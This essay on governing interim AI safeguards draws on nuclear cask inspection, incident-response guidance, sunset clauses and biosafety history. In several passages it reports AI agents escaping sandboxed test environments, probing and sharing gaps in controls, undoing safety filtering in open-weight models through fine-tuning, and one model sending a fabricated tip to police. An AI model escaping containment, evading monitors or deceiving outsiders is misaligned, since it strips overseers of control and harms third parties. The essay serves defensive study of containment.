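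Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a sharper challenge in October 2026. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they proved that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. How quickly a model relearns depends partly on how its weights store information, which can differ between two models that give identical answers. In an artificial example, a model with none of the removed information recovered the lost ability in a single step.

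They also tested two of the original Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one unfiltered. In short training runs, they could make the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse without changing what either model knew at the start. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. This conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, because they trained for only 293 steps, with three runs of each kind, while the original study trained for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered model also still did somewhat worse on questions held back from the training. It seems that filtering removes knowledge from a model, but that nobody has yet shown how long a capable attacker would need to put it back.

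Developers rarely publish the tests that would help answer this question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model for which hostile fine-tuning tests are known to have been reported before release.

These uncertainties are more serious because a published model can't be recalled. A developer can delete its download page, but copies remain on other sites and private drives, and no one has a list of them. It can publish a safer version, but the people who most want the unsafe one have no reason to switch. An ordinary software patch works because most users want the protection. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require a shutdown ability, but a company can't stop a model on a stranger's computer. The safeguard in a published model therefore has to withstand every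 attack invented later, without being repaired.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness, because many companies let customers fine-tune them and researchers have removed safeguards that way. That is a good reason to restrict fine-tuning services, but a company that discovers such an attack can still screen the training data, close the customer's account or withdraw the service the same day. The flexible hardware design suggests that developers might one day have similar control over distributed copies, through chips that hold the only keys to a model's weights. But a model that ran only on approved chips would hardly be open-weight in the usual sense, and developers would lose that control if one unencrypted copy leaked.

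### Which combinations last

The most promising safeguards combine barriers that fail for different reasons. For weights that a company wants to keep secret, this probably means a network without outside links, a hardware limit on how much data can leave each enclave, and sandboxes and monitors inside. The physical barriers limit the damage if the software fails, while the software handles misbehavior that stays inside the network. The case for this combination still rests mainly on engineering arguments and long experience with secret government networks. The SL5 standard is a first draft, and RAND is still calling for detailed designs and prototypes.

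Layers of software also help if they are independent, like the two network blocks that OpenAI added after the September escape. The Deep Ignorance experiments showed, however, that even complementary defenses can fail against a combined attack. Agents that need the live internet will have to rely on software layers, with narrow access rights and a stop mechanism that the agents can't reach, such as Control Room. Those layers can last only if the company retests them with each new model. For published weights, filtering the training data before release is the most promising measure so far, but there is no good evidence yet that any combination of defenses will last.

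Software controls are also quicker to put in place in an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to switch to the strictest level within six months of deciding to, which requires starting work on the buildings, chips and staff years earlier. Their target is 2028 or 2029. A company that faces a crisis before then will mostly have to rely on sandboxes, monitoring and unplugging cables.

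## How should an interim safeguard be inspected and maintained?

Whichever barriers a company chooses, someone has to keep checking whether they still work. AI companies have little settled practice for this, so it helps to start with an older field where operators inspect stopgaps under published rules.

American nuclear plants keep much of their used fuel in dry casks. Workers typically seal the fuel in a welded steel canister filled with inert gas, then put the canister inside a thick concrete or metal shell. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the first such site in 1986. The casks were supposed to hold the fuel until the government opened a permanent underground store, which it still hasn't done. The NRC has therefore had to decide how casks can safely stay in use beyond their original license terms, usually 20 years.

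### How the NRC renews a cask license

A site's operator must apply at least two years before its license expires, and the NRC can renew the license for up to 40 years. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Renewal of Specific Licenses and Certificates of Compliance* (2016) describes what its reviewers look for. The operator first lists every part that has a safety role and any other part whose failure could affect one of those. It then records each part's material and surroundings and uses them to work out how the part could age. For example, stainless steel can crack in salty air if welding has left it under tension and the salt absorbs enough moisture to form a film on its surface.

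The operator then has two options for each kind of aging. It can calculate that the part will still do its job at the end of the new term, or it can set up a program to watch the part and respond to what inspectors find. It can't simply assert that the designers built the part to last. A program has ten elements:

1. the parts and kinds of aging it covers
2. any preventive steps
3. what inspectors measure
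4. how, where and how often they look
5. how they track changes over time
6. the limits that trigger action
7. the action itself
8. a check that the action worked
9. control of records and procedures
10. use of experience from other sites and industries

An inspector has to be able to apply the limits, so the NRC wants numbers wherever they exist. It says words such as "significant", "minor", "few" and "routine" need a number or a definition when they describe aging.

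The NRC's example program for welded canisters shows how an interim safeguard can be inspected. Every five years, inspectors examine at least one canister at each site that needs inspection. They choose the one most likely to crack, such as an old, cool canister where salt collects. Radiation keeps inspectors away from the surface, so they use remote cameras. A red-orange stain one millimeter across beside a weld is enough to require a closer look.

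If the canister is clean, or has only surface rust from stray iron, it stays in service and inspectors return in five years. If they find a small flaw, they also examine other canisters at similar risk. If they find a larger flaw that the engineering code still tolerates, they return in three years. A canister with a flaw beyond that limit can stay in service only if the operator justifies it with an engineering analysis or takes steps to reduce the danger. The operator also has to look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and justify any decision not to repair. OpenAI's responders skipped the check for similar faults in July 2026, when they closed one route out of a test environment and restarted the tests.

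The five-year interval looks reasonable given how fast such cracks grow. In reactor parts, they have grown by roughly 0.1 to 0.9 millimeters a year. At the fastest rate, a crack would deepen by about 4.6 millimeters between inspections, while canister walls are usually at least 12 millimeters thick. Inspectors should therefore get at least two chances to find a crack before it goes through the wall, but only on the canisters they examine.

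Operators also learn from one another. The NRC's *Implementation of Aging Management Requirements for Spent Fuel Storage Renewals* (2021) endorses a shared industry database of inspection results and "tollgates", which are set points during the license when an operator must review everything the industry has learned and confirm that storage is still safe. As of 2021, the NRC had not approved using one site's results in place of another's for any part of a cask, because inspectors had examined too few canisters to know how much differences in site conditions mattered.

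By February 2025, inspectors had found no cracking or pitting on welded canisters at any site, according to the NRC's *Acceptable ASME Section XI Inservice Inspection Code Cases* (2025). The NRC therefore now accepts longer intervals between inspections. After three consistent inspections, most sites can wait up to 20 years, and those at the lowest risk can wait up to 40 years after just one satisfactory inspection. Sites at the highest risk get no extension. The clean record also means that nobody has yet had to use the later steps of the program on a cracked canister.

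The NRC also wants to cut steps that seem to add little. In June 2026, it proposed to stop issuing a separate regulation each time it approves a cask design, while keeping the safety review. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*, the NRC noted that these regulations had drawn few objections in almost 25 years, and it expects the change to save about 12,000 staff hours a year.

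Much of this method would suit AI safeguards, especially the numerical limits and the search for similar faults. The longer inspection intervals would not, because new models get better at finding flaws, whereas salt's ability to crack steel stays the same. An AI company should probably treat a sandbox as the NRC treats its highest-risk sites, where a clean inspection does not extend the time until the next one.

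### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that a control fails silently, so that only a test reveals the failure. Let λ be the average number of failures per year and T the time between tests, in years. The chance that the control has failed by a time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the fraction of time for which the control is broken:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

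When λT is small, this is close to λT/2, because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests and so lasts for half an interval.

A control that fails once a year on average, and that engineers test yearly, is broken about 37 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 4 percent, weekly tests to about 1 percent, and daily tests to about 0.14 percent, or 12 hours a year. The shortcut of multiplying the failure rate by half the test interval would give 50 percent for yearly tests, so it is only accurate for short intervals.

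The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that every test finds every failure, and that repair is instant. But repairs take time. If each one takes two weeks and the AI keeps running meanwhile, the control is out of action for nearly another 4 percent of the year, far more than the downtime that remains with weekly testing. If the AI stops until the repair is done, a slow repair costs money but adds no exposure.

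Failures that a test misses matter even more. Suppose the weekly test detects only nine in ten failures and a thorough yearly review finds the rest. The control is then broken almost 6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Testing daily would still leave it broken about 5 percent of the time, because nearly all of that time comes from failures that the quick test misses. Beyond a certain point, engineers gain more by making a test detect more of the possible failures than by running it more often.

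An agent that searches for gaps violates the assumptions more thoroughly. The failure rate can jump on the day a more capable model starts running, so it isn't constant. Failures are also no longer independent, because agents that can communicate may tell one another about a gap. Reading "broken 1 percent of the time" as a 1 percent chance of trouble assumes that attacks come at random moments, but an agent that keeps trying will probably find the gap soon after it opens. With weekly tests, the average fault lasts three and a half days, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day.

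The formula is still useful for ordinary faults, such as an alert that somebody switched off or a setting that an update changed, but it greatly understates the risk from agents that probe the barrier. A company should assume that these agents will find any gap that stays open for long, and should have people or other models search for gaps before the agents start work.

### Testing by the calendar and testing after events

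A calendar test happens on a fixed date, and an event test happens because something has changed. The NRC uses both for casks. Inspections happen at fixed intervals, but repairs, storms and other events can influence which canister inspectors examine.

The most important time to retest an AI safeguard is probably when a new model arrives, because earlier tests covered only weaker ones. A changed dependency should also trigger a test, since an update to somebody else's software can open a route the company never approved. The same applies to a new exception, a new outside connection or a gap in monitoring. A near miss should trigger a test too, even in another team's environment, because both teams may use the same software.

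Tests triggered by events depend on someone noticing the event, and slow configuration drift may not include anything that looks like one. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that in some of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet. Because the connection was there from the start, a rule to test after every change might never have caught it, but a routine test that tried to reach an outside address could have.

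The other weakness is that an AI laboratory may change its systems hundreds of times a day, and staff who have to review every change will soon approve them without looking. Automatic tests that take little time and computing power can run after every change. The laboratory needs a rule for which changes require the more demanding tests.

### Should a document state when it stops being valid?

Under DO-330, the aviation standard for tools used in certifying aircraft software, an unchanged tool used in the same setting needs no new approval. If only the setting changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must analyze which parts of the old approval still hold and renew the rest. A change matters if it affects the tool's contribution to certification, however small it looks.

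Christo Zietsman proposes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* to apply the same idea to the documents that govern AI, from company policies to the instruction files that tell an agent what it may do. Each document would state which events require a fresh review, how long it can go without one, what assumptions it depends on, and who must start the review. After any such event, anyone who wanted to keep relying on the document would have to show that it was still valid.

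Assumptions are the newest part of the proposal. Zietsman's example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers can prove that its neural network matches an approved table of responses for every possible input. But the table is based on the assumptions that sensors are perfect and that aircraft maneuver within certain limits. If the sensors are poor, the drone may be unsafe even though the proof is correct. Zietsman acknowledges that this kind of trigger is less developed than the others, partly because nobody has worked out how to monitor most assumptions.

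OpenAI's September escape suggests that the idea can work. The escape plainly contradicted a written assumption in the run's safety case, which made the failure easier to recognize, although the written assumption did not prevent it.

Zietsman had AI models score 34 governance files and found that none stated any condition for its own review, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. He designed the scoring scale himself, which he admits makes the result partly circular, and he has no data linking low scores to later accidents. Stating such conditions in advance has some precedent in regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices specify beforehand which changes they may make and what performance they must maintain.

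Making documents invalid by default can also be dangerous. If a document that forbids agents from using the internet lapses because nobody reviewed it, agents might then be free to go online. Permission to run a test should therefore lapse when its assumptions fail, but restrictions should stay in force until someone deliberately lifts them. With that change, the proposal seems worth adopting, because writing down assumptions takes little effort and gives an inspector something definite to check.

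### The October 2026 incident practices

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document's title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI.

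The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. National Law Review notes that "uninstructed" excludes actions that an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking. The distinction helps investigators decide whether the agent was at fault, but a sandbox that let an agent out needs the same repair whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own.

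The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a run, operators should give agents only the access they need, allow connections only to approved addresses, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should use AI for these attacks only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. During a run, operators should watch the model, the software around it, the machines and the network, and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits.

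When something goes wrong, operators should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. They should then cancel any passwords or keys the agents obtained and remove hidden ways back in. They should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, which moves monitoring closer to fail-closed.

The advice on restarting is the most useful for maintenance. Operators should rebuild from versions they have verified, then confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If OpenAI had followed this advice in early July, it would probably not have restarted its tests so soon. However, an incident may be hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently to the same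 situation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop held in May.

The practices are weakest on numerical limits and defined terms, where the NRC's rules are strongest. Under the practices, work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but the published accounts give no numerical limit on that risk. The definition of a control incident depends on the word "significant", which the NRC asks cask operators to define. Two companies could therefore follow the practices faithfully and report very different numbers of incidents.

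In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga also criticizes the practices for focusing on AI developers and neglecting the outsiders whose systems the developers' agents enter. He writes that about half of roughly 30 publicly disclosed cases reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Mitiga sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but a delay that long is hard to defend. If engineers tested for a silent fault only every five months, it would go undetected for about as long on average.

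The agencies may strengthen the guidance. NIST plans to revise its main guide to computer-security incidents to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance may have some force even while it is voluntary, because National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. California's suit against OpenAI involves much the same question of reasonableness.

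### A maintenance record for an offline test environment

Here is how an imaginary company might apply these ideas to its rule that agents in a test environment must stay offline. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No machine in the test environment may exchange data with the internet. |
| Coverage | Test machines, the network that manages them, shared internal services and the local store of software packages |
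| Owner | The head of research security and a named deputy. Either can stop any test, and neither reports to the team running it. |
| Assumptions | Approved files enter through one gateway, and nothing leaves. No shared service has an outside connection. Agents can't alter monitors or logs. Testers have attacked the environment using a model at least as capable as the one now running. |
| Routine tests | Every 15 minutes, a program tries to reach an outside server that the company controls. Every week, staff stage an escape to test the alarm and the automatic stop. Every three months, another team searches for unlisted connections. Every year, an outside firm repeats the search. |
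| Event tests | Before a new model runs; after a change to the network, a shared service or a dependency; after a near miss anywhere in the company |
| Limits | One successful connection, or five minutes without a signal from a monitor |
| Action | All runs stop automatically. Staff preserve the logs and check other environments for the same fault. |
| Repair deadline | Find the cause within three days and repair it within 14, or rebuild the environment. Runs stay stopped throughout. |
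| Restart | The monitors and automatic stop pass their tests, and a replay of the incident triggers the alarm. The owner signs a statement of the remaining risk. |
| Budget | Two engineers, one outside inspection a year and 2 percent of the environment's computing power, paid from the security budget |
| Exit condition | Agents may use a short list of websites once two outside teams, each with four weeks and the strongest available model, have failed to reach anything else. The company repeats this for each new model. |

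The test runs every 15 minutes, so it would catch an ordinary fault after seven or eight minutes on average, but it checks only the routes its programmers thought of. The searches are meant to find other routes. OpenAI's agents first got out through a shared internal service, which a test that checked only for a direct connection could easily have missed.

The weekly staged escape tests the whole response as well as the alarm, because at OpenAI in September the alarm worked but the response failed. A company that had recently practiced the response would have been more likely to find the fault in its automatic stop beforehand, and its staff would have known who had to decide.

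Keeping runs stopped during repairs removes most of the danger from a slow repair, but it also puts pressure on the owner to declare the work finished, so the owner should be outside the testing team and the restart depends on tests. The budget is separate for a similar reason. Monitoring can be expensive, as OpenAI has found, and a research manager who pays for it will be tempted to cut it when computing power runs short.

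The exit condition is the hardest entry to get right. Two failed attacks don't prove that a third would fail, and four weeks is an arbitrary limit. A stricter condition might never be met, which would make the rule effectively permanent. Still, an outsider could tell whether the company had met this condition, but couldn't do the same for a promise to restore access when safeguards improve.

A record like this can also become a form that people copy from one year to the next. One remedy is to connect it to the software that starts test runs, so that no run can begin while a required test is overdue or the owner's position is vacant. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, and staff should need a second person's approval to do so.

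### Who should inspect?

The company that runs a safeguard has to do most of the inspecting because it knows the system, can test it every few minutes and can act immediately on what it finds. Self-inspection can also be thorough, as OpenAI's red-teaming during the September pause showed.

But a company's inspectors often share the assumptions of the people who built the system, and a serious finding may delay their colleagues' work. They may also favor whatever is easiest to check. Under the nuclear industry's guidance, operators choosing which parts of a cask to inspect were to consider ease of access and workers' radiation exposure. The NRC endorsed the guidance but added that operators should choose parts based on what is likely to age, and that concern about radiation should guide the methods and equipment. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing its newest, best-documented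 environment and not an old shared service.

The NRC lets operators inspect their own casks and then reviews their inspection programs. *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation (ISFSI) License Renewal Inspection* (2024) allows about 180 hours for this review, with two or three inspectors on site. The inspectors go through the ten elements of each program and check that the operator has a documented way to choose the most vulnerable parts. They also compare the operator's repair records with its entries in the shared database, which makes it harder for an operator to keep a problem from the rest of the industry.

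AI has no equivalent yet. The October practices recommend independent outside auditors, but companies decide whether to invite them and what to show them. A visit every few years would also have limited use, because an AI test environment can change completely in a month. An outside inspector would need ongoing access to test results that neither the company nor its agents could edit. The TechRadar article points out that logs from the systems agents contact are especially useful because the agents don't write them.

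Outsiders also create risks, because they need access to secret systems and each extra organization adds another chance for confusion about who is responsible. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online arose between the company and an outside partner. One named owner should therefore remain responsible for the safeguard, however many people inspect it.

Human inspectors, inside or outside the company, will also often be too slow to stop an incident. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An inspector with only a few days at an AI laboratory might therefore do best to start a harmless test run, trigger an alarm without warning the staff, and time how long the run takes to stop.

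## Should an emergency measure carry an expiry date?

The imaginary company's offline rule has an exit condition but no expiry date, so it would stay in force if nobody ever tried to meet the condition. Legal scholars disagree about how much expiry dates help in emergency laws. The answer seems to depend on what the measure requires and what the law goes back to when the measure ends.

### The case for a date

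An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to a law's supporters, because the law lapses unless they win the votes to renew it. Gersen recounts that Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding partly on this ground. Legislators would have to justify the army in public every two years, which would give the opposition a regular chance to warn voters.

How heavy that burden is depends on the permanent law that applies if the measure expires. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal votes and concludes that the outcome depends on what that law is and whether certain key legislators can accept it. Legislators who find it intolerable may therefore renew a temporary measure they dislike. This fits the European rule on scanning private messages, which governments accepted on narrower terms after the old rule had lapsed and scanning had stopped.

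Gersen's main argument for expiry dates is that they make legislators decide again once they have better evidence. People tend to overestimate dangers that are new, recent or vivid, and legislators who respond at once have little evidence. When the law expires a few years later, they know more and may be calmer. Gersen accepts that the first response may not be excessive, since the public may have ignored a real danger until something went wrong. He therefore wants legislators to be able to act quickly, with a presumption that laws on newly recognized risks will be temporary. He also expects expiry dates to make lobbyists more honest, because a company that misleads legislators will need their votes again.

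His own case study gives that last idea little support. After the attacks of September 11, Congress set up a temporary program to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers argued that terrorism, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, was impossible to price. But the industry had sought similar help with natural disasters in three earlier Congresses, a fact the hearings did not emphasize. Congress renewed the program in 2005 with somewhat higher thresholds for payment and a new expiry date.

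Kysar (2011) is more skeptical, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Evidence from Israel partly supports her. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of all laws in Israel's first parliament to 15.4 percent in its nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied expired, but he found reason to doubt the link between temporary laws and better regulation. Expiry dates may therefore be better at ending laws than at improving them, which is still useful if the main worry is that a measure will outlive its purpose.

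A date can also make a measure easier to adopt. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether interrogators should be allowed to use physical means on terrorism suspects. When people saw only one proposal, 60 percent approved a temporary version and 55 percent a permanent one, a difference that was not significant. In another experiment, people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. About 44 percent chose a temporary period, 39 percent rejected the policy and 17.5 percent approved it permanently. A date seems to attract support mainly when people see it as a compromise.

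The people who chose a temporary period also tended to pick the shortest one offered. One year got 32.5 percent of the answers when it was the shortest choice, but only 12.6 percent when six months was also available. A drafter could therefore make almost any period look modest by listing longer ones beside it. It would be better to base the period on how long the necessary tests or repairs will take.

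Congress is already considering an expiry date as a compromise on AI. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period. The temporary measure here benefits AI companies, and its expiry date gives supporters of state regulation a reason to accept it.

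### Routine renewal, waiting and deadlock

The first objection is that officials will renew the measure out of habit. Motsenok and colleagues found that 59 percent of participants would approve the interrogation policy when it was new, while 75 percent would extend it if it was already in force. They had not told anyone whether the policy worked. Support rose about as much when the policy had existed for six months as when it had existed for five years, which suggests that habit may set in by the first renewal. The participants were ordinary citizens judging one policy in one country, and some may have assumed that an existing policy must have worked.

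The researchers suggest requiring a larger majority for an extension, but that would also make it easier for a minority to end a safeguard that is still needed. Requiring supporters to present current evidence is a milder remedy, though Congress sometimes looks at evidence and ignores it. Gersen recounts that it kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Renewal was not automatic, however, since Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in the same period.

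A second worry is that companies will do as little as possible and wait for the rule to end. The rule would then look less effective than a permanent one would have been, and legislators who treat the first term as an experiment may end it for that reason.

A company can be better off holding back an investment in compliance when a rule is due to expire. Suppose a containment rule is in force, and a company could build an isolated test facility for $5 million that would save it $1 million a year in compliance costs. The company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If the rule is permanent, the savings are worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or $10 million, so the company should build the facility. If the rule will certainly end after three years, the savings are worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or $2.71 million, so it should not.

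Now suppose that legislators renew the rule every three years with probability r. A new term is worth as much as the first one, but it starts three years later, so the company multiplies its value by 0.9³, or 0.729. The savings are then worth, in millions of dollars:

2.71 / (1 − 0.729r)

This exceeds $5 million when r is above about 63 percent, so a company that expects renewal will invest much as it would under a permanent rule. The first two objections therefore partly offset each other, because companies have little reason to wait if renewal is routine. The problem is greatest for new rules with no record of renewal, which include almost all AI rules. A company that has not invested also has more reason to lobby against renewal, as chipmakers lobbied against the AI diffusion rule before its main duties began.

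Temporary rules can also waste effort. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014) list "duplicative switching costs" among the drawbacks of temporary law, since people may have to adapt to a rule and then change back. They add that the law may be of lower quality. These drawbacks matter little for an order that switches a model off for a few weeks, but both could be serious for a rule about buildings and networks.

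The most serious objection to an expiry date is that a safeguard may lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked, as US surveillance powers did in 2020. Renewals also compete with other work for legislators' time. Gersen cites research finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

Drafters can reduce this risk by specifying what happens when a measure lapses. If a halt expires without a vote, for example, the law could let the model return to service but require close monitoring for another 60 days. Drafters could also guarantee a vote before the deadline, so that party leaders can't end a safeguard by leaving it off the schedule. But legislators can still vote down a useful measure, and drafters can't prevent that without making the measure permanent.

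### Fourteen days, thirty days or ninety

The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 order proposes letting the executive act alone to make a company suspend public access to a model, but only after officials produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Officials would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

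Under the Cato Institute essay's proposal, a state governor could declare an AI emergency at once on the basis of objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short window, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still have an end date, and each renewal would need another vote and fresh evidence. The law would also exclude sweeping powers such as commandeering private property.

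The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The requirement for a written finding might have mattered more, because the government never publicly identified a specific threat. A federal version of the 14-day rule would have forced Congress to vote by June 26, which was also the day Commerce first relaxed the order.

Legislative approval is a stronger check but a less reliable one, because many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year. Between sessions, a Texas governor would have to call a special session within days or let the declaration lapse, however serious the danger. The law could avoid this by starting the 14-day period only once legislators can meet, with an outer limit of perhaps 45 days.

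If renewing an order requires "new" evidence, the order could lapse just because nothing has changed. A company may have done nothing about a dangerous flaw, leaving officials with no new facts to report on day 30. Officials should instead have to show that the danger still exists, for example by repeating the original test on the current version of the model. That would make it hard to renew an order by copying the previous notice.

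The House's Frontier Act comes close to this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.

Each order would also have to list the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would have to rescind the order once the company met those conditions or the risk had passed, even before the 90 days ran out. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict an advanced model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for the government to avoid the time limits by sending another export-control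 letter, though officials could still send one for a different stated reason.

### A halt, a reporting duty and a containment standard

Short time limits work best for a halt to a single model. The halt harms the company and its customers every day it lasts, and the danger may come from a flaw that engineers can repair in weeks. An early deadline makes officials check whether the repair worked. If the danger instead comes from the model's general abilities, 30 days will probably change very little. Officials would have to keep renewing the halt, and it would be better for legislators to write a longer-lasting rule through the normal process.

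A duty to report incidents takes years to become useful, because serious incidents are fairly rare and analysts can spot a trend only if companies report by the same rules throughout. A lapse of a few months would leave a gap that nobody could reliably fill later. Reporting also costs companies relatively little, so the duty does less harm if it lasts too long. Legislators could reasonably leave it in force and review it every three years or so to see which reports led anyone to act.

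A containment standard is the emergency measure least suited to a short expiry date. It may require new buildings, separate networks and trained staff, which few companies will pay for if the rule could expire within a month. The standard's technical details still need frequent revision as models improve, so legislators can make the duty to contain dangerous models permanent and require a regulator to update the details.

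### How biologists loosened their own rules

The early rules on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms, show how people can relax a containment standard in steps. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. This risk was unproven, but nobody could rule it out.

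The moratorium was voluntary and had no end date. The letter instead called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments.

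The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. The lowest physical level, P1, meant ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For biological containment, scientists used strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to be able to preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory.

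Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they needed either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with the more thoroughly tested EK3 bacteria. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, such as deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

Evidence accumulated while the work continued. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Scientists working for the NIH also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and tested whether it could infect mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. In January 1979, the NIH relaxed many of its requirements. A year later it allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest containment level, and soon exempted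 much of that work entirely.

This approach had several advantages over a single expiry date. The NIH could lower one requirement at a time and raise it again if something went wrong. It gave researchers a reason to study the danger, because good evidence would make their own work easier. The NIH also remained responsible for the rules after the emergency, and an amended version of the guidelines is still in force.

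The process had weaknesses too. The NIH regulated research that it also funded and wanted to succeed. The historian Susan Wright later argued that public accounts of the Falmouth meeting made the experts sound more reassuring than they had been. Above all, the danger turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, so no serious accident ever tested the rules.

AI developers would also have a harder time building up evidence, because AI models keep changing, whereas K-12 remained essentially the same strain. An AI version of these rules would therefore have to return new models to stricter containment by default until testers showed that a lower level was enough.

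### The virus research pause

The American pause on funding risky virus research had no such steps. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" studies that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

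The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials could meet that exit condition by finishing a document, even if no one had learned how to make the experiments safer. The NIH exempted some of the affected projects. Consultants produced a long study of risks and benefits, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the health department lifted the pause in December 2017 when it adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one.

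The three years were useful because they produced a review system that gave funders more formal guidance than they had before. But the argument over the research itself continued. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written another policy.

People can treat an end date loosely, as they did in an earlier research pause. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making bird flu spread between mammals. They resumed about a year later because governments and funders needed longer to agree on conditions. The extra time was probably sensible, but outsiders could infer almost nothing from the original figure about how long the pause would last.

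### A short pause as a bridge

Some people want a pause on AI to lead to something much longer. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue for an international halt, possibly lasting decades, to the most advanced work. They acknowledge that the institutions and monitoring equipment it needs won't be ready immediately, so they discuss a short pause to allow time to build them.

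The United States might pause alone at first if its companies were far enough ahead. This would give diplomats time to negotiate and show other countries that the US was willing to make a sacrifice. If the lead were small, China would have to pause too. Barnett and Scher do not specify how much time the short pause would need to provide, although the whole plan depends on it.

If the pause has a fixed end date and the treaty isn't ready by then, companies resume the work that the pause was meant to stop. Rival governments that know the date may also decide to wait for it. But without a date, officials could keep emergency powers for years while negotiations made no progress. The Cato Institute essay warns more generally that governors may go on using emergency powers after a crisis has largely passed and ordinary lawmaking is possible again.

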